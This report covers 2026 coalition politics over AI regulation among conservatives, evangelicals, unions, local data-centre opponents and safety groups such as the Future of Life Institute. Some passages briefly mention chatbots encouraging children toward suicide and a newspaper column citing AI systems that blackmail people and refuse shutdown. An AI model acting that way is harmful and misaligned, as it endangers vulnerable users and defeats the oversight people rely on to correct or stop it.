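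After Trump came out against guardrails, most Republican voters still supported regulation, and Bannon and other activists kept asking for it. Far fewer Republicans with power have been willing to defy Trump.

### Family, work and faith

Many conservatives came to AI from earlier, unsuccessful campaigns to protect children online. In March 2026 some of them founded the Alliance for a Better Future, whose policy council includes the Institute for Family Studies, the Heritage Foundation and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Its launch video showed parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots, some of which had encouraged suicide. Brandon Guffey, a Republican legislator from South Carolina who lost his son to sextortion (blackmail over sexual images), said in the alliance's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) that the country had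 failed for twenty years to protect children from social media.

The Alliance says it favors innovation, and its chairman, Tim Estes, wants American AI to beat China's without "copying China's values". It objects to companies that treat children and workers as raw material. A safety advocate who wants AI development halted would have more trouble joining it than one who wants companies to be liable for harm.

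Macias (2026) reports in *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* that the group planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026, but it doesn't seem to have named its donors. Estes's child-safety company could gain from stricter rules. That doesn't make the parents' stories less true, but an ally would want to know who is funding the group. The safety side also lacks transparency about its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes the use of nonprofits to hide donors and points out that Leading the Future's super PAC, unlike its nonprofit, names all of its donors.

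Evangelical leaders have come closer to the safety advocates' main concern. In 2025 the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump in favor of AI that cures diseases and against "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". According to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, the letter came weeks after Pope Leo XIV spoke of AI's challenge to human dignity and labor. Safety advocates draw almost the same distinction between useful tools and uncontrollable machines in their statements, and people can accept it without opposing technology in general.

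The Future of Life Institute has sought religious supporters. Its *Christianity in the Age of AI* lists evangelicals, a Catholic religious educator and a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints among its signatories. Several hold posts in the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, which Rodriguez leads, so the names come from fewer independent groups than their number suggests. A pastor's signature also doesn't bind his congregation. The institute has gained more practical support in Florida. It says Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, told state agencies in March 2026 to work with it on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

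### Humans First

Humans First is the clearest attempt by AI safety advocates to build a conservative movement, and the most disputed. The idea came partly from Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered technology for Bannon's podcast, *War Room*. Allen objects to transhumanism because it puts human inventions above God's creation. He has never been convinced that AI will destroy humanity, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to start a movement with. In the summer of 2025 he began discussing the idea with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of what followed. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has also funded the center.

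Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organization in January 2026, and the center lent it money to start. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, led its left wing, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who founded Women for Trump, led its right wing. Kremer had helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser, another Tea Party organizer, who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended her because she could turn out large numbers of ordinary people.

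In March, Humans First held town halls in several states. More than fifty people came to one in a Manhattan church. Spitfire News reported that the audience was mostly liberal and that three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organizing. Allen sat in the back corner. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that David Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" on X half an hour into the meeting.

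The experiment ended a month later, when Humans First announced that it would work only with conservatives, with Kremer as chair, and that the progressives would form their own organization. Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan movement, left. Kremer told Rob Crilly of the Washington Examiner that left and right used different words and worked in different ways (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). She also thought that a movement's members had to trust its leaders, and that this was hard when the leaders' partners had wanted Kamala Harris to be president. Transformer suggests that attacks from Sacks, Andreessen and other people close to Trump also played a large part.

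The new group Humans First made its most ambitious demand in May, when Bannon and about sixty others signed its letter to Trump. They asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before release, and compared this to the rules for aircraft and nuclear materials. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) notes that even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval. About three dozen of the signatories were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Toscano, Miller, Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. The letter therefore came partly from people who already belonged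 to the safety movement, but the church leaders had no obvious connection to it.

Trump had planned to sign a broad order on AI on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives. The order he signed on June 2 asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, and it imposes no license or permit (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The letter's signatories had wanted mandatory review, but the order only requests it. Even that request may not have resulted from their letter, because the White House was already considering its options when the letter arrived.

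Conservative critics call Humans First a front for effective altruists, and they are right about its origins. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, finances Coefficient Giving, which gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between late 2022 and early 2024. Kremer says that she has never taken Moskovitz's money and doesn't know him, and that the group had separated from the center before she joined. But by August the group hadn't repaid a loan from the center, and she wouldn't say how large it was.

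The critics are less convincing when they treat the group's supporters as fake. Schmad's *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* (2026) found that Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists had helped with the group's protests against data centers on July 18. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers and AI* (2026) took this as proof that the group was lying about being conservative. Such help would also be expected if people of all parties dislike data centers. Low turnout is a better criticism, since videos of five of the protests showed small crowds.

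Some of the critics also have undisclosed backers. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier and has written much of the case against Humans First, advises the advocacy arm of the Innovation Council. This pro-industry group reportedly planned to spend $100 million on Republican candidates. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found no information about its donors, but did find deleted web pages on which the council called worries about AI and jobs a hoax.

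### Censorship, federal power and China

Sacks's charge of censorship goes back to the coronavirus pandemic, when Twitter removed posts that contradicted official health advice and Biden administration officials pressed platforms to take down more. Many conservatives concluded that people used the word "safety" as a pretext for silencing them. The Dossier argues that AI rules would put the same people back in charge. Its best evidence is that Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, wrote in 2025 that Musk and other "oligarchs" had dismantled the teams that moderated social media. The Dossier also asks who would decide whether a model served the common good, and whether a company would have to satisfy Democratic officials before releasing a product.

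Thomas's group is progressive, and the AI safety advocates who want tests for bioweapons are asking for something much narrower. Kremer uses the same history to argue for regulation, since the companies that banned Trump from their platforms now want few limits on what they do with AI. But it can be hard to separate dangerous abilities from unwelcome opinions. The signatories of the Humans First letter named disinformation and threats to elections among the risks of AI, and a future administration could interpret those words broadly. Safety advocates could reassure conservatives by writing a law that covers specified abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and forbids regulators from considering the political slant of a model's output.

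Conservatives who distrust federal power have a related objection. They worry that licensing powers Trump's officials use sensibly might be abused under his successor. Progressives have the same fear about Trump's own administration. Spitfire News pointed out that any federal law these allies pass together would first take effect under Trump, and that the left would have little say in how officials used it. This shared suspicion may be one of the better foundations for a joint bill, since both sides have a reason to keep the regulator's powers narrow.

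Protecting children can also increase surveillance. Humans First campaigned for a Florida bill that would have required a parent's permission before a child could open an account with an AI companion. To enforce such a rule, companies would probably have to check the age of every user, adults included. Nearly everyone at the Manhattan meeting raised a hand when asked whether they feared mass surveillance. The bill passed Florida's senate, but the speaker of the house, a Republican, refused to hold a vote on it.

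The fear of losing to China is harder to answer because it may be correct. If American companies wait for approval and Chinese companies don't, American companies lose ground, and they lose more the longer they wait. In October 2026, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Export controls partly address the fear, because they could slow China enough to allow time for testing in the United States. Visa restrictions could strain the coalition, because many AI researchers are immigrants and progressives would object. Neither measure would satisfy those who want a halt, which would need a treaty with China.

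### How to keep AI from becoming a party issue

AI safety advocates agree that they don't want AI to become a partisan issue like climate change, but they have tried different ways to prevent it. AE Studio and Miller both adapted their arguments to their audiences. This is ordinary politics as long as the arguments are compatible. An advocate can truthfully talk to a pastor about chatbots and children and to a general about stolen model files. It is riskier to tell one audience that AI need not slow down and another that it must stop, because opponents read the public posts on LessWrong.

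Others think conservatives should do the talking. AE Studio advised that lawmakers needed to hear from genuine conservatives, not people pretending to be conservative. Kremer can say things to Trump's supporters that no Berkeley researcher could. But the attacks on Humans First grew worse after the safety advocates put her in charge, so having a conservative leader protected the group less than the advocates had hoped. Conservatives who lead will also choose their own demands. A group that began with a concern about losing control of AI now also campaigns against data centers and for visa restrictions.

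One veteran of campaigns for economic equality and lower emissions suggested that left and right should support each other without merging or coordinating closely. He didn't want to pretend to be a conservative or to make conservatives pretend to be on the left. Humans First, which is divided into two organizations, has a similar structure. Its weakness is that nobody is responsible for settling disputes between the two halves when a bill is being considered, and the left half had already lost McCoy by the summer.

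Ben Cumming, a spokesman for the Future of Life Institute, is more optimistic about working together openly. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. All four had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Hardin (2026) announced for the institute. The newspaper added that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

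Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, is trying to stay out of party politics. It recruits people of all parties and wants to make AI safeguards a significant issue in the 2028 election. Its ultimate aim is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control. It is too early to tell whether such a movement can keep conservatives involved. The original Humans First did so for about a month.

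At a local level, people have sometimes formed these alliances without a strategy. Renee Spaziani, who sides with neither party, helped organize the Humans First protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in July. Some progressives had emailed her beforehand with worries about the group's conservative politics. She didn't know about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally until a journalist told her on the day of the protest. More than 30 people came despite heavy rain and wildfire smoke, including Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Most of those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First except its name.

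## AI safety advocates, unions and working communities: accounts from those involved

Unions have paid staff and contracts that bind employers, which most of the new groups campaigning against AI lack. Since 2024 several unions have backed an AI safety bill or signed a letter alongside AI safety groups. But unions' own demands are mostly about what happens at work, and the construction unions are campaigning for the data centers that many other critics of AI want to stop.

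### What unions ask for

A union can try to limit AI through a contract or a law. A contract expires and covers only the workers it was negotiated for, while a law covers everyone in a state or country but needs a majority of legislators to pass it.

The principles that the AFL-CIO adopted in October 2025 call for employers to negotiate before they introduce AI, warn workers of job cuts in advance, and provide retraining. The federation also wants rules that would apply to every employer, such as human review of automated decisions and protection for workers who report misuse. It wants AI systems to be tested before and during use, and large financial penalties for companies whose systems harm workers or the public. AI safety advocates ask for much the same on testing, whistleblowers and penalties. But the principles don't mention the loss of human control over AI, and they discuss testing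 mainly as protection against systems that employers use.

Actors have sought protection from AI through both contracts and laws. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike for 118 days in 2023 and won a contract with AI safeguards, according to City News Service's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024). The next year, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. According to SAG-AFTRA, AB 2602 bans contract terms that let a replica do a performer's work unless the contract describes the intended uses and a lawyer or union represented the performer. AB 1836 requires an estate's consent before anyone uses a replica of a dead performer. These laws also protect performers who have no union contract. Screenwriters relied more on bargaining. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract bars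 studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating AI output as source material, though writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

Nurses have found bargaining harder. National Nurses United held rallies against hospital software that calculated how many hours of care a patient needed and automated the handoff between shifts. According to an article by Lois Danks in the Freedom Socialist newspaper, the union wants contracts that let nurses overrule any AI decision and require union approval before a hospital installs AI. Hsu found that some hospitals had agreed to negotiate, but that nurses hadn't been able to stop hospitals from using these systems entirely. A nurse's right to overrule software is a small, practical form of the human control that safety advocates want to preserve, and it might be a good subject for their first conversations with nurses.

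Truck drivers have more reason to seek legislation, because a company that runs driverless trucks may never have employed them or signed a contract with their union. The Teamsters asked California to require a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have done so.

Unions have also sought state laws on automated firing. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2025) urged Newsom to sign SB 7, which would have required a person to review any decision by software to discipline or fire a worker and to find other evidence for it. He vetoed that too. The federation tried again with SB 947, which would stop employers from relying solely on software for these decisions. The state senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 9 before the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment analyzed it (*SB 947*, 2026).

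### Where unions and safety groups have met

Four episodes show how much contact there has been.

| Episode | Labor organizations | AI safety groups | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Service Employees, SAG-AFTRA, food and commercial workers, Iron Workers, state federation | Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm and Encode, as sponsors | Disasters caused by frontier AI |
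| People's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Service Employees, American Federation of Teachers, university professors, Writers Guild East | None on the launch list | Present harms to workers, consumers and the environment |
| AFL-CIO president's visit to Sacramento, February 2026 | AFL-CIO, state federation | None reported | Automation and jobs |
| Letter to Congress, spring 2026 | AFL-CIO, Service Employees, teachers, communications workers and others | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Future of Life Institute | Protection of workers |

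SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to have safety plans and a way to shut the models down. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a light-touch measure that would write into law what the largest companies had already promised voluntarily.

SAG-AFTRA took no part while SB 1047 was before the legislature. On September 9, 2024, after the bill had passed, the union wrote to Governor Newsom in support of it, arguing that people had used AI to make fake pornographic images of its members. The bill was about disasters such as mass casualties and would have done little about such images.

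Some actors went further and signed a Hollywood letter supporting SB 1047, which took the warnings of grave threats from AI seriously. The Los Angeles Times (2024) lists SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, among the signatories. They wrote, as quoted by The Verge, that the bill was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone." Newsom had already signed the two replica laws that month, so the actors weren't offering support for SB 1047 in exchange for them. But signing a letter required little of them, and Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

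Ten months later, more than 90 organizations launched the People's AI Action Plan in response to the Trump administration's plan for AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, helped lead it. The AI groups that joined were mostly concerned with present harms, including the Algorithmic Justice League and the institute that Timnit Gebru founded. It isn't clear whether the organizers left out AI safety groups or those groups chose not to join. The unions probably weren't the obstacle, since the Service Employees had supported SB 1047 the year before.

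The coalition's demands left some room for safety advocates, because they included letting the public decide that some AI technologies should never be used. But its leaders talked about more familiar concerns. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, told reporters that whenever people asked about jobs, air, water and children, the industry would answer, "But what about China?" Safety advocates get the same answer when they ask for slower AI development.

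In February 2026 the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, went to Sacramento to support Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California federation. Gonzalez accused Newsom of leaving unions out of discussions about AI rules and warned that union volunteers would have little motivation to knock on doors for a presidential candidate who ignored the technology taking their jobs. The Los Angeles Times column *Unions square off against AI — and Newsom — in push for regulations* opens with AI systems that blackmail people and refuse to shut down, but those examples come from the columnist. The union leaders she quotes talk mainly about work. She names no safety group at the event, though some may have attended.

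By spring some safety groups were supporting labor's demands. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces a letter whose signatories ask for federal protections for workers and for states to remain free to pass stronger laws. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed it even though it doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, and the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. Unions had already endorsed the safety groups' bill, SB 1047, so the support now ran in both directions. A stronger sign of alliance would be safety groups spending money or lobbyists' time on a bill like SB 947.

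Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, has come closest to adopting the safety advocates' main concern. In September 2026 she said warnings that rogue AI agents could wipe out humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. She and Shuler were both listed as speakers for that month's Pro-Human Assembly, described in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Locally, the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, founded in 2026, includes two unions with about 1,000 members each, a university effective altruism group and a group of student Democrats.

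### Working communities outside unions

Most American workers don't belong to a union, and many who have become active on AI started with a local dispute. Mickle reported on several of them in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (The New York Times, April 2026).

Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, didn't know what a data center was until they learned that officials had approved one 300 yards from their home. It would use more than four million gallons of water a day, and Bart Snyder feared for the pond where he fishes for bass. He sued to stop the project and paid for a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it. The Snyders describe themselves as "hard-core Republicans" and support Trump. They said the best result of the fight was getting to know people with different politics, and that they would work with anyone who opposed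 data centers.

That offer crosses party lines, but it is about a building, and a law on testing frontier models wouldn't protect the Snyders' water. The friendships might still help safety advocates, because people who have worked together on one dispute are more likely to listen to each other about the next.

Jack and Cathryn Gardner came to AI safety advocacy through a personal grievance. He is a rock bassist in Boise, Idaho, and she teaches elementary school band. After he found that AI had made songs using copyrighted music, they started a local affiliate of PauseAI, a nonprofit that wants to halt AI development and receives some money from effective altruists. The affiliate has 10 volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition. PauseAI had about 30 active local groups by then, up from five in 2025. These numbers are still small, and the Boise group has attracted mainly artists, so the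 growth doesn't show that PauseAI can recruit farmers or warehouse workers.

Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, became involved after hearing that a friend's AI companion had nearly destroyed a marriage. He invited the leader of a local AI education group, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, to an hour-long discussion at his church. Since then he has helped write materials for clergy and spoken at other churches, whose congregations already had reason to trust him. He wants what he calls common-sense regulation, not an end to AI.

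Towns that have lost factories don't always welcome data centers, even when they need the work. Fortune (2025) reported that the village council in Lordstown, Ohio, tried to block a developer from building a $3.6 billion data center campus on industrial land. The region had lost 40 percent of its manufacturing jobs in two decades. The mayor said that four council elections in November 2025 had depended on whether candidates opposed such projects. One resident said he couldn't afford higher electric or water bills. The voters who later rejected data centers in local ballots across Ohio faced similar choices, though it is unclear from Fortune's interviews how typical these reasons were.

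Some local campaigners dislike the labels used for them in national politics. The technology industry often dismisses its critics as "doomers". Sandy Bahr, who directs the Sierra Club's Grand Canyon Chapter, told Mickle that people had called her many things over the years but that "doomers is a new one".

### The construction unions

Data centers have brought construction unions more work than many of their leaders have ever seen. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, reports a union official's estimate that data centers account for at least 40 percent of members' working hours in the Columbus, Ohio, area. The figure is at least 50 percent for one electricians' local near Washington. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years while power plants closed, but is now putting together a class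 of more than 200.

Opponents say these jobs are temporary. Don Slaiman, political coordinator for the electricians' local, told Hsu that its contracts extend years into the future and that members will keep upgrading the equipment after the buildings open.

The unions' share of data center construction work is uncertain. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union says, based on its own survey, that its members work on more than 90 percent of U.S. data center projects. A construction trade association thinks only about a third of data center labor is unionized, as in other commercial building. Both could be right, because a project counts toward the first figure if it employs any of the union's members. So the argument for "union jobs" is stronger at some sites than at others.

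Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, defended working with technology companies by saying data centers "would still be getting built" even if his union supported a moratorium. This is a reasonable defense of taking the jobs, but it doesn't explain why construction unions lobby against laws that could stop or slow the building. They worked against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and against proposed standards in Illinois that would have made data centers supply their own energy. In Pennsylvania, state senator Katie Muth said she had trouble getting fellow Democrats to support her data center bill because they could choose a weaker one that unions backed.

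Some construction unions have threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose data centers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*. Gonzalez had made a similar threat in Sacramento for a different reason, so a Democrat could lose union volunteers by being either too friendly or too hostile to the AI industry.

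Other unions want construction to stop for now. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reports that the nurses' union, the university professors' association and the Association of Flight Attendants support a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would pause data center construction until the federal government has safeguards in place. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) points out that the AFL-CIO can't easily support the bill because North America's Building Trades Unions is one of its largest members.

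Local meetings can set workers against each other. In Joliet, Illinois, union members sat in the front row with signs asking the city council to vote for union jobs, and resident Alicia Morales complained that they had bullied people on the way in. In Hobart, Indiana, the president of an Ironworkers local thanked council members considering an Amazon data center for being "the adults in the room" and said most people there didn't know about taxes or business. Such remarks may make residents slower to see unions as allies on AI.

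The Iron Workers supported SB 1047, which suggests that safety advocates can keep the support of some construction unions as long as their bills regulate AI models and not building permits. The Sanders bill ties construction to AI safeguards, so electricians would be out of work until Congress agreed on those safeguards.

Jacobin argues that construction unions could use the public's hostility to data centers to demand more from AI companies on safety, job protection and the sharing of profits. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades, already tells communities to ask companies for better plans or money for schools instead of rejecting data centers outright. But the agreements Levy describes cover construction and training, and none limits how a company may use the computers once they are running.

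### Time, membership and company money

Unions and safety advocates often focus on different time frames. A nurse wants to overrule tonight's staffing software, and union leaders have to show results before the next contract vote. SB 1047's supporters were mostly worried about models that didn't yet exist. The two groups can still cooperate, as SAG-AFTRA's letter showed, but this difference affects what each will accept in a compromise. A union might give up testing of future models in exchange for a rule on firing that helps its members now. The difference may be shrinking, since Weingarten now describes rogue AI as a present concern.

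The groups also seem to have few members in common, but the evidence is indirect because no survey appears to have counted union members among AI safety advocates. Tom Perriello, the candidate in rural Virginia, wrote in The New Republic that conversations at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center began with "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, while voters at home began with their children, parents and jobs. Some advocates have urged their colleagues to visit union halls and churches, and admit that the movement has made little effort to do so. Lobbyists may provide some contact between the groups. Shane Gusman, who wrote SAG-AFTRA's letter on SB 1047, also testified for SB 947 on behalf of the Teamsters, according to CalMatters.

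Money from AI companies also causes distrust, and Anthropic's gift to Public First gives unions a reason to be wary. But unions have their own ties to AI companies. In the summer of 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) started a National Academy for AI Instruction with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Education International, a global federation of teachers' unions, called it the first partnership between a union and technology companies on AI. That same summer, the AFT joined the People's AI Action Plan, which attacked the technology industry's influence. Google gave $10 million to a union-backed training program for electricians, and North America's Building Trades Unions issued a joint statement with OpenAI in March 2026.

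Some teachers objected to their union's deal. In *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten*, DeAngelis (2025) and another New York chapter leader complained that ordinary members had little say in how the academy began. Weingarten had defended the project, arguing that if teachers didn't help shape the technology, others would do it for them. Less than a year later, she was calling for limits on students' use of AI (Sparks, 2026). The academy evidently didn't stop her from criticizing the industry, but it does make it harder for her union to reject a safety group solely because Anthropic helped pay for its work.

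### Should job loss come first?

Some people think the case for AI safety should begin with jobs. Before the midterms, Shuler called AI the greatest threat to jobs in a very long time, according to a report in the Swedish labor magazine Arbetsvärlden, *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026). Messages about work also ranked first in the Seismic Foundation's test. Many communities have already lost an industry. Perriello's district includes the site of Dan River Mills, which once employed 14,000 people in a city of 40,000 and had sent the last of its work overseas by 2006. Teachers there told him that AI would be "Nafta on steroids", referring to the trade agreement that many workers blame for factory closures. An advocate who starts with extinction may seem to be ignoring a danger these people have experienced.

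AI safety advocates have good reasons not to make jobs their main argument. Congress could require advance notice of layoffs and pay for retraining without making any frontier model safer. AI companies can also answer this argument by offering jobs, as they have done with the construction unions. Jensen Huang of Nvidia predicts that AI will create more jobs than it removes. If he is right for even a few years, a campaign built on warnings of mass unemployment will lose credibility, and so may its warnings about loss of control.

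Perriello's account suggests that voters don't rank the dangers the way campaigners do. He had planned not to mention AI for the first months of his campaign, but voters asked about it at every event in his first week. Parents wanted to protect their children from addiction and self-harm, and several pastors suggested that the devil was at work through AI. The farmer who feared "rogue bots" had been talking about the cost of fertilizer and diesel. At a town hall in Pittsylvania County in September 2026, a third of the questions were about AI, or more than half if questions about data centers are included.

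A candidate's stories are weak evidence of what a whole district thinks. Perriello had been interested in AI for years, and people who go to town halls follow politics more closely than most. But he had planned to avoid the subject, so he is less likely to have prompted voters' worries about it. He drew four demands from the conversations. The first is that no one be allowed to risk human extinction for profit, and the others are safe products, a say in decisions, and jobs that pay enough to support a family.

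He wrote that people can assume a lawnmower won't blow up because its maker has to follow regulations and can be sued, a comparison that could help in writing a bill. The AFL-CIO and many safety advocates and religious conservatives also want AI companies to be liable for harm. But liability applies when a product goes wrong, so it wouldn't cover a bookkeeper who loses her job to software that works as intended.

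## What the groups have signed together and where they still disagree

Union leaders, pastors and AI safety advocates have all signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which includes a demand that AI companies be liable for harm. The Future of Life Institute organized the declaration, the October 2025 statement on superintelligence and the Pro-Human Assembly of September 2026. Because the institute issued the invitations each time, the lists of names partly reflect its contacts and don't show that a union and a church would work together without it.

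### The superintelligence statement

The signatories of the 2025 statement want broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support before developers may build superintelligence. More than 700 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute released the statement on October 22, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute put the number above 15,000 that evening.

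Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, introduced the first signatories for the institute, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* adds Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter. (The article discloses that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher.) Neither article named a union leader or the head of a leading AI company as a signatory, although the heads of three such companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

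People who agreed on little else could sign the statement because it left the difficult questions open. The full text, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, gives no measurable way to distinguish superintelligence from the models already on sale. It also doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how the United States would get China to stop.

A poll the institute released with the statement found that 30 percent of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent thought developers should wait for confirmation that it could be made safe and controllable. In the White House, by contrast, science office director Michael Kratsios had recently dismissed existential risk, and David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" a week earlier. The Decoder also pointed out that the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month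 pause had not slowed the industry.

### The New Orleans meeting

The institute's next effort was an in-person meeting of about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans from January 26 to 28, 2026. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, had already tried the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the New Orleans attendees didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room.

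The institute left out the large AI companies on purpose. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures program, told Nguyen that corporate interests, because of their size and money, tended to take over the conferences she attended. The institute had included AI companies in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and representatives of Google endorsed the 23 principles it produced at a conference in Asilomar, California.

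Participants could repeat what they heard in New Orleans but not who said it, and Nguyen describes the guest list as private. However, a working page for the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists about 100 people with their employers. Twelve worked for the institute and at least fifteen for other AI safety groups, such as PauseAI US and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. About seven worked for religious organizations and four for conservative ones: two at the Heritage Foundation, one at the journal American Affairs, and Joe Allen of *War Room*. Only one worked for a labor organization, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. Some of the people listed may not have attended, but if the page is roughly right, safety advocates far outnumbered unionists and conservatives.

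Allen was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed. Even the least popular principle was approved by 94 percent of those present, so only five or six people can have objected to it. But agreeing committed them to little, since nobody had to promise money, staff or a vote. Signatories endorse "the spirit" of the principles, and the institute alone wrote the preamble, in which it attacks a "race to replace" human beings.

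*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America among the organizations that signed the declaration. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Moore endorsed both it and the earlier statement, so some of the cross-party support came from the same few people. The unions were the most important addition. The institute at first listed the AFL-CIO too, then issued a correction because only the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, had signed. The declaration therefore doesn't commit the federation or its member construction unions. Heritage and the American Civil Liberties Union both had staff on the list for New Orleans, but Hardin names neither as a supporter, though his list is incomplete.

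Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, couldn't attend the meeting but helped draft the declaration. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety. She expected lawmakers to be more nervous if other unions, religious organizations and some political opponents joined in.

The institute hosted the meeting, but nobody seems to have published what it cost. CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* names Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn as early supporters of the institute, but they may not be its current funders. In February 2026 the institute began "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign worth up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity it can't campaign for candidates, so its partners have to do any election work.

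### What the declaration offers each partner

Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34 principles, but the final text has 33. A draft listed the principle "Capability Honesty" twice, which may explain the difference.

The table sorts the principles by the partner that would gain most from each. Others could reasonably sort some principles differently, since an off-switch, for example, protects everybody. A principle counts as specific enough for a law if it describes a duty or ban clearly enough for a court or inspector to check compliance.

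| Partner that gains most | Principles | Specific enough for a law |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | Human Control Is Non-Negotiable; Meaningful Human Control; No Superintelligence Race; Off-Switch; No Reckless Architectures; Independent Oversight; Avoid Societal Lock-In; Independent Safety Standards | Off-Switch; No Reckless Architectures |
| Religious conservatives and parents | Defense of Family and Community Bonds; Child Protection; Right to Grow; Pre-Deployment Safety Testing; No Behavioral Addiction; No AI Personhood; Avoiding Enfeeblement | Pre-Deployment Safety Testing; No AI Personhood |
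| AI ethics, privacy and consumer groups | Capability Honesty; Bot-or-Not Labeling; No Deceptive Identity; Trustworthiness; Data Rights and Privacy; Psychological Privacy; Failure Transparency; AI Loyalty | Bot-or-Not Labeling; No Deceptive Identity; Data Rights and Privacy; AI Loyalty |
| Populists on the right and left | No AI Monopolies; No Corporate Welfare; Genuine Value Creation; Liberty; No Regulatory Capture | None |
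| Workers and unions | Shared Prosperity; Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions | None |
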